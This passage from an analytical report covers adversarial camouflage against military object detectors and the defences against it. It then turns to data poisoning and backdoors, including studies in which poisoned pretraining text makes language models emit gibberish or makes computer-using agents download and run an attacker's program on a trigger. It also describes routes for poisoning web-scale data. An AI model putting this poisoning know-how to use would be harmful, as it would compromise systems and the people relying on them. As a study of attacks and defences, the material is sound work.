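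Locating patches accurately mattered less than expected. NAPGuard located them best, but NutNet protected the detectors better. PAD did well on digital images but fell behind several other methods on photographs of printed patches, because it often mistook the people for patches and masked them. A defence that masked a truck in the same way would hide it from the detector, which is what the camouflage is meant to do.

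Natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, are harder to find. NAPGuard raised AP from 37 to 79 against one conventional attack, but only from 73 to 81 against a natural-looking one. Making the patch look natural weakened the attack, so it did little damage to begin with, and the defended detector ended up performing slightly better than it did against the conventional attack. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless count the smaller gain as a failure of the defences.

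Adaptive attacks, which an opponent computes with full knowledge of the defence, are a more serious problem. To defeat LGS, the attacker only has to make the patch smoother. Segment and Complete (SAC), which uses a trained model to outline patches, was also easy to bypass. PAD held up fairly well because it relies on a large model through which gradients are hard to compute. Jedi held up because it looks for disorder that a patch seems to need to be effective, so removing the disorder also weakens the patch.

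All these methods assume that the patch is a small part of the picture. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, varied the patch's size to test FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong responses inside the network. With a patch whose edge was a fifth of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, the detector kept an AP of at least 53 with the defence, compared with 37 without it. When they made the patch one and a half times as wide and optimised it against the defence, the defence no longer helped.

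The team then printed whole outfits, which resemble a fully painted vehicle much more closely. They made one outfit's pattern by attacking the undefended Faster R-CNN detector alone, and the other's by attacking three versions at once: the undefended one, one with FNC and one with adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Two people wearing the outfits turned in circles in front of a camera. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the person.

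| Defence | Outfit computed against one version | Outfit computed against three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96 |
| SAC | 96 | 96 |
| NAPGuard | 96 | 96 |
| FNC | 95 | 98 |
| Jedi | 79 | 88 |
| LGS | 28 | 83 |
| IDBD (entropy and gradients) | 25 | 70 |
| Adversarial training | 5 | 65 |

SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same results as no defence, so they evidently masked nothing that affected the outcome. Both were trained to find patches, and an outfit has no patch with an edge around it.

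SAC also worsened detection when there was no attack. In simulation, it lowered the detector's AP for people in clothes with a random pattern from 89 to 48, presumably by masking the clothes. Such a defence might turn ordinary stripes, which have only a modest effect on many detectors, into effective camouflage.

### Certified defences and what they guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a stated kind can succeed against it on a given image, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents one for object detectors. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it makes two partial images, each with one side blanked out, and runs the detector on all 120. A patch that a line doesn't cross lies wholly on one side of it, so one of that line's two partial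 images is free of the patch. If enough of a truck remains in that image, an ordinary detector will find it. The software then merges the boxes from all the partial images with those from the full one.

The team measured the guarantee on photographs with labelled objects. For each object, a program tried every patch position and checked whether some patch-free partial image still produced a usable box. The patch was a single square covering 1% of the image, and the team set the detector to find 80% of the objects in clean pictures. With one detector on a standard set of photographs, the guarantee held for 58.9% of objects if the patch had to stay well away from the object, but for only 18.0% if the patch could lie on it.

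The lower figure is the relevant one for vehicles because a crew can put a patch anywhere on its vehicle. Even for those 18%, the proof guarantees only a box with the right class that overlaps some part of the object. It also cannot be applied to a new image from the field, because the check requires knowing where the object is.

One per cent of an image can be enough to contain a distant target. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, it equals a square 144 pixels wide, which would fit a truck measuring 100 by 40 pixels. The guarantee does not apply to a pattern painted over the whole truck, whatever the distance, because a mask that removes all the paint also removes the truck.

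The method reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly (AP fell from 94.3 to 92.9), but it needs a great deal of computing. Xiang and colleagues estimate that it could process 25 frames a second with further optimisation and eight graphics processors, which is far more hardware than a small drone carries. Defending against two patches is also much harder. In a small trial with two patches of half the size, the guarantee for patches on the object covered 5.1% of objects.

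Newer work has improved the guarantee for classifiers, which name what a picture shows without locating it. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, assume one rectangular patch of known size and slide a mask across the image in a fixed grid. A mask of width M covers a patch of width p completely only if the patch's centre is at least p/2 from the mask's edges. Each mask therefore accounts for M − p possible positions of the centre, and an image of width L needs

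⌈L / (M − p)⌉

masks along each side, where the brackets mean rounding up. For their images of 224 pixels, masks of 48 and a patch of about 32 (2% of the area), that makes 14 masks a side, or 196 in all. The team arranged the grid so that six masks cover every patch position, which multiplies the number by six. If the patch has fooled the classifier in all the other copies, the six copies without it still agree on a different answer, and the software picks that one.

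The guarantee held for 75.5% of images in ImageNet, a large standard collection, compared with 62.1% for the best earlier method. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. The new method needs only one round of masking, while the earlier one used two, so its computing time grew with the square of the number of masks.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with a weaker guarantee that may suit an intelligence system better. The method guarantees an alarm for every harmful patched version of a certified image, but not a correct classification. It can also certify images that the model misclassifies when they are clean, which earlier methods of this type could not. An alarm is useful if an analyst is available to check the image, but much less useful on a drone in its last seconds of flight.

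Uncertified methods often do better against real attacks. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison with a single patch, YOLOv3 had an AP of 69 with the certified ObjectSeeker and 87 with the uncertified NutNet. But the attacker in that test had not adapted the patch to either defence. An adapted patch might lower NutNet's score, while ObjectSeeker's guarantee would still hold.

### Training on attacked images

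Adversarial training changes the detector itself. It looks for parameters θ that still give a low loss L after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

At each training step, the software computes a change to the image that raises the detector's loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed image. The detector gradually comes to rely on cues that are harder to disrupt. After training, it runs as fast as before, which matters on a drone's small chip.

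The hard part is choosing which changes to allow in training. Small patches don't prepare a detector for a pattern that covers the whole surface, but large unrestricted patches hide so much of the object that the detector has nothing left to learn from. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that doubling the width of the training patches halved the detector's AP against one type of patterned clothing. They instead combine small, strong patches with faint noise over the entire image. They divide each patch into 64 pieces and keep the half that would raise the loss most. They also leave about half of the objects without a patch so that the detector still finds ordinary objects well.

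They then computed attacks directly against each defended detector. The table gives AP for simulated people, with two published methods of making patterned clothes.

| Defence of Faster R-CNN | No attack | AdvTexture clothes | AdvCaT clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| FNC | 81.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Training with faint noise only | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
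| PBCAT | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Adversarial training works far better than any other defence against patterns that cover the whole surface. It slightly reduced accuracy on real photographs without an attack, from 96.2 to 95.4 AP. Training took about as long as usual because the software computes the attack and the parameter update in the same pass.

However, the gain depends heavily on the detector. With a newer design called DN-DETR, PBCAT reached 56.8 against the second type of clothes but only 16.8 against the first. The published comparison leaves out the YOLO family, the target in most research on vehicle camouflage.

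A less restricted attack might also do more damage. The two clothing methods in the table limit the pattern, one to repeating tiles and the other to shapes that resemble ordinary camouflage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed such restrictions and attacked a detector trained with the older noise-only method. Its AP fell to 6, compared with 30 and 40 in the table. Nobody has published the same test on PBCAT. Based on the 5% in the clothing trial, an army could expect adversarial training to defeat patterns that an opponent computed against a different model, but it should not expect the same protection if the opponent obtains a copy of the army's own model.

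### Reading the image at several scales

Some patterns work only at the size the attacker computed them for. In the desert trial with the Jeep, a digital patch lost its effect when the researchers shrank it by about a tenth. Zhang and colleagues at RAND therefore recommend enlarging and shrinking each image before detection, with a separate model for each range of sizes. If the models disagreed, the system would send the image to a person. Zhang's team considers a patch extremely unlikely to succeed at every scale, but did not test the defence.

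The patches were unusually sensitive to size, but attackers can design a pattern to work at many sizes. RAND also suggests a simpler version of the defence, a single model that recognises vehicles at the smallest possible scale, which would force an opponent to build impractically large patches. This works against a board on the roof, but a pattern covering the whole vehicle takes up the same share of its pixels at any scale.

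Analysing an image at several scales also has ordinary drawbacks. Doubling its width and height quadruples the number of pixels to process without adding detail. Shrinking it discards detail, and a truck 20 pixels long may become unrecognisable at 10. If the system accepts a vehicle found at any scale, it also accepts the false alarms from every scale. Three models with 30 false alarms each could produce up to 90 in total. Raising the confidence threshold to reduce them also loses some of the trucks that the extra models found.

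### Tracking a vehicle from frame to frame

Video gives the detector many attempts at the same truck. If r is the number of independent attempts per second and q the chance that each one succeeds, the average time between detections is

1 / (r · q)

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern that works in 99% of frames (r = 30, q = 0.01) leaves an average of 3.3 seconds between detections. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres in that time, and a tracker has a fair chance of linking two detections that far apart on a road.

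The RAND team states in a note that this calculation assumes independent errors, but neighbouring frames look nearly alike. If errors last a whole second, the detector either finds the truck in all 30 frames or misses it in all of them. It then has only one independent attempt per second, and the average interval between detections is 1/(1 × 0.01), or 100 seconds. In that time, the truck travels about 1.7 kilometres and may turn off the road.

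The difference is larger still for a drone that has the truck in view for only ten seconds. The chance of missing it throughout is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) if errors are independent, but about 90% (0.99¹⁰) if they last a second.

Clustering has one advantage for the defender. Tracking software often waits for several detections close together, because a single one could be a false alarm. If it requires three within a second, the average wait with independent errors rises from 3.3 seconds to roughly 100 seconds. With clustered errors, the wait stays at about 100 seconds, because detections come 30 in a row. Tracking therefore gives much less protection against a 99% miss rate than 3.3 seconds implies, whether errors are independent or clustered.

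But no outdoor daylight test of a pattern on a vehicle has come near 99%. The worst-affected detector missed the wrapped Peugeot in 17% of photographs. At that rate, even if errors last a second, the detector finds the car every 1.2 seconds on average. Against the physical patterns tested in daylight so far, simple tracking may be the cheapest effective defence. Tracking fails if the pattern works consistently from the drone's direction of approach, because the average over all directions then no longer applies.

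### Combining several sensors

Paint that fools a camera doesn't affect radar, so adding a different kind of sensor should help more than adding a second camera. How much it helps depends on how the system combines the sensors' results. If a camera, a radar and a third sensor each miss 10% of trucks, independently of one another, a majority vote misses only the 2.8% of trucks that at least two sensors miss. If a pattern defeats the camera completely, both remaining sensors have to detect the truck, and the vote misses it 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as the radar would alone.

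The vote makes a vehicle that keeps its radio off harder to detect. The radio receiver has nothing to pick up, so if a pattern also defeats the camera, the system misses the vehicle however clearly it appears on radar. Accepting a detection from any one sensor would avoid this, but the system would then also accept every sensor's false alarms and decoys.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND base their warning about voting on the fatal Uber accident of 2018. From the official investigation, they conclude that two of the car's three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact. With two of the three wrong, a majority vote would have failed too. The example is indirect, because they also infer that the car's software did not use voting and apparently used the reading from whichever sensor had reported last.

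The accident is better evidence about the value of memory in tracking software. The software discarded the pedestrian's track each time it reclassified them, and it treated any object it classified as "other" as stationary. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions, and the investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

The RAND team recommends something like a multi-hypothesis tracker, which keeps several explanations of the same object open and adjusts their weights as evidence arrives. If w_i is the weight of explanation i and z a new observation, the rule is

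new w_i ∝ w_i · P(z | i)

where P(z | i) is the probability of that observation if explanation i is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern has led the system to give a weight of 0.7 to "building" and 0.3 to "truck". The radar then reports that the object has moved. The probability of such a report is 0.5 for a truck and 0.01 for a building. Multiplying gives 0.15 for "truck" and 0.007 for "building", so after rescaling the weight of "truck" is about 0.96. The camera can go on labelling the object a building without much effect.

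This kind of tracker also keeps both possibilities when two detections could belong to one object or two. The number of combinations grows quickly on a busy road, so the software has to drop unlikely ones, and a patient opponent might cause it to drop the true one. The tracker also needs sensible values for P(z | i). If developers measured how often the camera mistakes a truck for a building using only unpatterned trucks, the system will give the camera's reports too much weight when a truck is patterned. If the truck is parked, the radar also has no movement to detect.

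The RAND study did not build or test a fusion system, so the case for fusion rests on reasoning and the Uber accident. The reasoning is strong for paint alone, which affects one sensor, but weaker for an opponent who combines paint with radar reflectors and radio silence.

### Noticing a new pattern and retraining

Even with these defences, developers still have to notice each new pattern, obtain images of it, retrain the model and distribute the update. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the contest over radar in the Second World War, in which each side's devices failed repeatedly and the advantage went to whoever replaced them faster. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, distributing new software takes hours and training people in new procedures takes weeks. They do not estimate how long it takes to notice an attack, which they say depends on luck, how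 often people make spot checks and statistical alerts.

Developers get a labelled training example when an analyst rejects a false alarm from a decoy, but not when the system misses a truck, because nobody reviews that image.

Random spot checks find missed vehicles slowly. If one frame in 10,000 contains a truck that the detector missed, an analyst who looks at 500 random frames a day will find one every 20 days on average. It is more efficient to check frames where other evidence suggests a vehicle, such as when the radar reported one and the camera did not, or when the daily count on a supply road has suddenly dropped. The drop could also mean that the trucks have taken another route, so someone still has to look at the pictures.

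Ukraine avoided this problem with Russia's striped trucks because bloggers posted photographs of them. Retraining still takes thousands of images, according to an estimate Todd Humphreys gave RFE/RL. Developers can collect them from drone video or render the new pattern on 3D models of trucks, much as attackers do when computing a pattern. Real images show the trucks more accurately, but the opponent decides what appears in them and so has some influence over the next model.

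Variety in the training images seems to matter more than an exact match to the attack. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch-finding defences on dozens of kinds of patches, then tested them on two kinds left out of the training set. Against one of these, the detector's average precision (AP) rose from 4 to 71 with SAC, but only from 18 to 22 with Ad-YOLO. Ukraine might therefore do better to train on hundreds of invented paint schemes than to wait for each new Russian one, although the Ad-YOLO result shows that this doesn't always work.

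How well retraining protects a vision system depends on how quickly each side adapts. Suppose Russia repaints its trucks every four weeks, and Ukraine needs two weeks to notice and one to retrain. The updated model then works against the current paint for one week in four. If Ukraine notices within two days, that rises to almost three weeks. Cutting retraining from a week to a day instead would raise it to almost two. Repainting thousands of trucks also takes longer than sending an updated model to a drone unit, so the side doing the painting may struggle to keep up.

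A detector that learns to ignore colour and markings and accept anything shaped like a truck will find more striped army trucks, but it will also mistake more delivery lorries for military vehicles. The new paint has changed those cues, yet they are often what distinguishes a military vehicle from a civilian one of the same shape, as in Geert De Cubber's example of the military bus and the school bus.

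RFE/RL notes that Ukraine's drones attack trucks on roads that civilian vehicles also use. Suppose 1,000 civilian and 50 military vehicles use such a road in a day. If lowering the detector's threshold raises the share of civilian vehicles it marks as military from 1% to 5%, the number wrongly marked rises from 10 to 50, as many as there are military vehicles. Adding correctly labelled pictures of striped military trucks and civilian trucks to the training data is slower than lowering the threshold, but it preserves the detector's ability to tell them apart.

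### Secrecy, spare models and scrambled images

Keeping the model secret makes an attacker's work harder, and Zhang and colleagues advise the US military to protect model parameters and training data first. In their experiment, though, the benefit was modest. The classifier was only ten points more accurate against an attacker who knew nothing about it than against one who knew everything. They acknowledge that revealing design details gave attackers only a minor advantage, and say defenders should weigh the benefit of secrecy against the cost of protection. Secrecy can help more with detectors, because patterns made to fool one often work poorly on others, but it isn't reliable there either. The photographs that Fang and colleagues edited to fool one detector also worked against detectors not used in training.

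Keeping the defence secret has similar limits, because an opponent that prepares for several defences may also beat one it doesn't know about. In the clothing trial, LGS and IDBD worked well against the outfit computed for the undefended detector. The second outfit defeated them in 83% and 70% of frames respectively, although neither was among the three versions Zhang, Hu and colleagues had attacked.

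The RAND team tested "shelved" models as a defense against model theft. The defender splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, deploys one and keeps the rest in reserve. If an opponent steals the deployed model, the defender replaces it with a spare whose parameters the opponent doesn't have.

The spares were weak because each had learned from less data. Under a black-box attack, a classifier trained on all the data kept an accuracy of 18%, while three classifiers trained on a third each kept only 10% to 12%. A full classifier whose parameters the attacker had stolen kept 8%. Switching to a spare after a theft would thus have gained two to four percentage points, but training on only a third of the data would have lost the defender six to eight points until a theft occurred. The team recommends the method only where theft is very likely. It might suit drones that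 come down behind enemy lines, particularly if the developers have so much data that a third of it is enough.

Another defense is to scramble every image in a secret way, for example by shuffling its pixels, and to train the model on scrambled images. An attacker who can't reproduce the scrambling computes a pattern for the wrong input. The RAND team found that this made attacks much less effective, however much else the attacker knew. But shuffling cuts accuracy by 20 percent, even when no one is attacking. A drone would also have to carry the secret on the same chip as the model, so an opponent that captured the drone intact could recover both.

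## Corrupting the data a model learns from

Retraining helps a detector recognise a new paint scheme only if the new training data is sound. An opponent who poisons that data can build an error into the model, and a simple mark on a vehicle may be enough to trigger it.

### How a few examples can change a model

Training reduces the average loss over all examples, so a few random labelling mistakes usually matter little. If labellers mark 50 of 10,000 truck pictures as buildings, those 50 have little in common, and the correctly labelled pictures outweigh their effect on the model's parameters. An attacker can make a few bad examples matter by giving them a shared feature that the good ones lack, such as a yellow square.

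A much simplified classifier shows the effect. Suppose it scores an image for "truck" as

s = w · x + v · t

Here x stands for ordinary features such as wheels and windows, and w for their weights. The number t is 1 if the image contains the yellow square and 0 if it doesn't, and v is the weight of the square. The classifier converts s into a probability p that the image shows a truck. If y is 1 for images labelled "truck" and 0 for all others, each training example changes v by an amount proportional to

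(y − p) · t

In clean images t is 0, so they leave v unchanged no matter how many there are. Only the poisoned images change it. If these show trucks with the square and are labeled "building", y is 0 and each one lowers v. Eventually v is so low that the square outweighs all the evidence from wheels and windows.

In a real network, the same parameters help process both squares and wheels, so clean images do interfere. A feature that appears only a few times may have no lasting effect. Still, the formula suggests why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data.

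### False labels and correct labels

The simplest poisoning uses false labels, such as "building" for a truck. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) calls this a dirty-label attack and defines the poisoned share as ε = M/N, where M of the N total examples are poisoned. Anyone who opens one of these examples can see the label is wrong, so the attacker has to keep M small. If 100 of 50,000 images have false labels, a reviewer who checks 500 at random will find one on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none. A single wrong label also looks like an ordinary mistake.

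In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only the images and keeps the labels correct. The attacker adds the square to pictures of buildings, hoping the model will associate it with "building" and later apply that label to a truck that carries the square. This is harder because the model can already recognize a building from its walls and roof. In the formula, p is already close to y, so each example hardly changes v.

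*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that three earlier methods failed when the poisoned images kept their correct labels, even with 10% of the data poisoned. *Mithridates* (2023) also finds that these clean-label attacks need a larger poisoned share, because the alterations must be faint enough for the image to look normal. However, the attacker can poison more examples because spot checks of the labels find nothing wrong. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) studies a supplier well placed to do this, who provides pictures of only one class, which the customer combines with data from other sources.

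Some poisoning attacks use no mark and try to make the model misclassify one particular image. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a comparison of such methods, gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to misjudge their own red car. It found that the attacks were highly specific to the picture used to prepare them. A drone films a truck from a new angle in every frame, so an army would gain little from an error tied to one photograph.

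### Backdoors and the accuracy test

A backdoor ties the error to a trigger that the attacker can present again. Let T(x) be image x with the trigger added, y the correct label and y* the output that the attacker wants. The attacker's aim is

f(x; θ) = y for clean images, and f(T(x); θ) = y* when the trigger is present.

Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, both express this aim as a sum of two errors to minimise. In the notation used here, it is

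E[ L(f(x; θ), y) ] + λ · E[ L(f(T(x); θ), y*) ]

where λ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal performance. The attacker doesn't have to carry out this minimisation. If a share ε of the training data consists of triggered images with the label y*, ordinary training minimises the same sum, with λ equal to ε/(1 − ε). The developers' own training therefore implants the backdoor.

An accuracy test measures only the first term, because its images don't contain the trigger. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) shows how little such a test reveals. Its experiments included CIFAR-10, which the RAND team also used and which has 50,000 small photographs for training. The table gives results, in percent, for ResNet18, a common network.

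| Share of training data poisoned | Accuracy on clean images | Success rate of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.92 | |
| 0.1 | 94.00 | 1.54 |
| 0.2 | 94.14 | 72.31 |
| 0.4 | 94.20 | 85.05 |
| 1.0 | 94.38 | 99.44 |
| 3.0 | 94.31 | 99.79 |

With 100 poisoned images (0.2%), the trigger worked nearly three times in four, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than without poisoning, probably by chance. The attack's results varied widely on other networks. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, the trigger worked 87% of the time on DenseNet121. On VGG19, it worked less than 2% of the time with 0.4% poisoned, but 99% of the time with 1% poisoned. An attacker who doesn't know the model's design can't predict whether a hundred images will be enough.

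Testing a model on images from the same contaminated collection makes a backdoor even harder to detect. If the attacker used false labels, some test images contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label, so the test counts the backdoored model's wrong answers on those images as correct.

### Detectors, aerial images and radar

An attacker can pursue more aims against a detector than against a classifier. *BadDet+* (2026) traces the research to a 2022 attack called BadDet, which could make a false object appear, change the class of one object or of every object in the picture, or make an object disappear. In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add another aim for images taken from above. They shift the boxes in the training data so that the detector draws its box in the wrong place when the trigger is present. A system that took coordinates from such a box would report the wrong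 position for a real truck.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) tested triggers that people can wear. The team collected about 11,800 real images and video frames with everyday items such as T-shirts and hats. One trigger was a plain blue shirt that cost about $3.50 online, and the backdoor was meant to make the detector miss anyone wearing it. In tests where a developer trains an existing model further, the attack on the CenterNet detector succeeded 78% of the time on average. These results are more relevant to vehicles than most because the trigger was a physical object recorded by a camera.

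Thermal cameras are open to the same kind of attack. *Physical Backdoor* describes temperature-based triggers for infrared detectors and reports digital and physical tests of them. Such a trigger could work at night, when a painted mark would be invisible.

Dräger and colleagues studied attacks on two tasks that use aerial and satellite images: naming the type of scene and assigning every pixel to a class. Earlier work had used a white square 25 pixels wide as the trigger, which any reviewer could spot. Dräger's team instead blended a second picture faintly into the whole image, keeping only its broad light and dark areas so that there were no sharp edges to notice. They report a high success rate, but a truck crew could not use this trigger because it covers the entire image. The attacker would have to alter the image file again at the time of use, and someone with that much access could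 edit the truck out instead.

For radar, Hou and colleagues used MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank and the ZIL-131 truck. They studied federated learning, in which several organisations train copies of a model on their own images and send only the parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. Nobody running the server sees the images, so one dishonest participant can poison its share undetected. The trigger was a small bright pattern hidden in the image file and hard to tell from speckle, the grainy noise in all SAR images. The table gives results in percent for simple averaging without a special defence.

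| Share poisoned | Accuracy on clean images | Success rate of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.21 | 88.50 |
| 20 | 88.73 | 95.70 |
| 30 | 85.34 | 97.30 |

Each share is a fraction of the dishonest participants' own data, so the poisoned fraction of all the data was smaller. In a separate experiment without poisoning, accuracy was 94.97%. If the two experiments are comparable, the backdoor reduced accuracy by between four and ten points, which developers could notice but might blame on noise or uneven data. The paper's own defence reduced the backdoor's success rate at the lowest share to 3.2%.

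### A painted mark as a trigger

A backdoor can turn an ordinary mark into camouflage. With a backdoor, unlike an adversarial pattern, the attacker chooses the mark first and training makes the model respond to it. The mark can therefore be small, easy to paint and unremarkable to a soldier, such as a coloured band or a unit badge. The T-shirt study gives a similar example, a company uniform that causes a self-driving car to overlook everyone who wears it.

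The mark must still be recognisable in the camera's image. With the invented camera from the Jeep calculation (f = 960), a mark one metre wide spans about ten pixels at 100 metres and three at 300. According to *BadDet+*, a 2024 study found that detectors trained on digitally inserted triggers often fail to respond to the same triggers in the physical world. The study's remedy was to add photographs of real triggers to the poisoned data. *DETOUR* (2026) compares detector backdoors by whether the trigger works anywhere in the picture and from several viewing angles. A mark on a moving truck must do both.

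A trigger also has to be rare. If civilian lorries often carried the same red band, the training data would contain many of them with correct labels, which would weaken the association. Nor can an army use a trigger on all its trucks for long, because the opponent can retrain on correctly labelled pictures of them. A trigger is better suited to a single important operation. Hershkovitz calls this dormant poisoning, in which the manipulation stays inactive until a crisis or a particular trigger, and defenders can't be sure in the meantime whether their model is clean.

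### Routes into the training data

Public data is the most accessible route. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that two common ways of building datasets left them open to tampering. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses rather than files, so anyone who buys a lapsed address can choose which picture later users download. Other collections copy Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that Carlini's team estimated an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used collection for training language models.

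Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined comments on ordinary web pages. They multiplied the probabilities of three steps:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) · P(comment survives text extraction) · P(page passes the filters)

Their estimates were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. Automated software could do that, though the team simulated the comments without posting any. Advertisements didn't work because the crawler doesn't save their text.

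Attackers can also plant backdoors in shared models. Dräger and colleagues point out that developers often start from someone else's dataset or published parameters because collecting data and training a network are expensive. Hartnett and colleagues took a standard detector and trained it further for the Jeep trial. If its publisher had planted a backdoor, further training on clean military images might not have removed it. The 78% success rate in the T-shirt study is a reason for concern about this kind of attack.

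People who handle the data have more control than outsiders. A labelling contractor can assign false labels, and poisoning a model with falsely labelled examples takes far fewer of them than poisoning it with correctly labelled ones. Souly and colleagues mention that opponents could infiltrate contractors, but say researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web. An insider in the laboratory can also choose which data goes into training and which tests the model must pass.

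### Images that the enemy staged

An army that retrains on battlefield images lets its opponent choose part of the training data. The opponent can also influence the labels, though it normally can't assign them. In a Breaking Defense article, Deborah Frincke, then research director of the US National Security Agency, described a system in which analysts marked each of a model's outputs right or wrong, and their answers improved the model over time. If an analyst mistakes an inflatable truck for a real one and marks the model's detection right, that answer becomes a label, and the retrained model gives similar decoys higher scores.

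Correct labels don't always protect a model from corrupted data. In a hypothetical case, an army paints a blue band on all its decoy trucks and none of its real ones. The opponent identifies the decoys, labels them correctly and retrains its model. The army then paints the band on real trucks, which the model classifies as decoys. This is a clean-label attack. Such attacks are often weak because the model can learn to classify the images without using the planted feature. Here, a good decoy looks just like a truck, so the band is the only feature that separates the two classes, and the model is likely to rely on it. The army would still have to give up many decoys, and couldn't know whether the opponent was using the pictures for training. The opponent could protect itself by collecting pictures of decoys from several places and periods, and by having labellers ask what distinguishes them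 from real trucks.

Automatic labelling adds another risk. Some developers save work by having the current model label new images. Any truck that model misses enters the training data as background, which trains the next model to miss it as well. The opponent can also fake signals instead of staging objects. Hou and colleagues mention sensor spoofing as a way to get triggers into an organisation's own radar images.

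Military datasets are often small, which makes them easier to corrupt. A hundred staged pictures make up 0.2% of a 50,000-image dataset but 2% of a 5,000-image one, which is roughly the size Humphreys suggested for retraining on Russia's striped trucks. But a small dataset is also easier for people to check image by image.

### Language models and the 250 documents

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. In 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that an attacker does not have to write much more text to poison a larger model at this stage. Most researchers had previously described the risk as a share of the training text, which suggested that larger models were safer because they train on more of it. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion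 parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and random fragments of words, to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this had almost no effect on the result. This agrees with the simplified formula, in which clean examples without the trigger don't change the trigger's weight.

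The team found the same pattern in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example answers, so that the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the amount of clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

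The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a finished assistant distort an intelligence summary. The researchers chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it during pretraining, but an analyst would notice it at once. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the stages that turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

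Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models to operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text to create a backdoor meant to make the models download and run an attacker's program, and kept all later training clean. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the model will read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which can occur on a computer without the attacker's help. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

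| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Backdoors can thus survive clean post-training. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning. The form of the poisoned text also mattered. The results in the table came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. Imitation conversations that demonstrated the behaviour reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0% with the rare string.

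But the successful attack took about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 short documents contained about as much text as the 250 longer ones that reliably caused gibberish in the earlier study, but they had almost no effect here, where the behaviour was more complex and the model went through post-training.

Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. However, they trained all three of their models on the same amount of text, while developers usually give larger models more. Poisoning 0.1% of a collection of ten trillion word fragments would take about 50 million documents of the length they used. The evidence on size is mixed. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that larger models lost more of this bias in post-training.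 The smallest kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The trigger may explain the difference. A general preference affects ordinary answers, which post-training can correct, but clean examples rarely change a response to a particular string. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changes during training.

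When Graf and colleagues had software rewrite the poisoned text, as some developers do to improve their data, the gibberish disappeared but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. For intelligence work, ordinary words are probably the more worrying trigger, because the name of a town or a brigade appears in reports without an opponent having to plant it. An opponent who only wants to get a false claim into one summary can more easily plant a document that the finished model will read.

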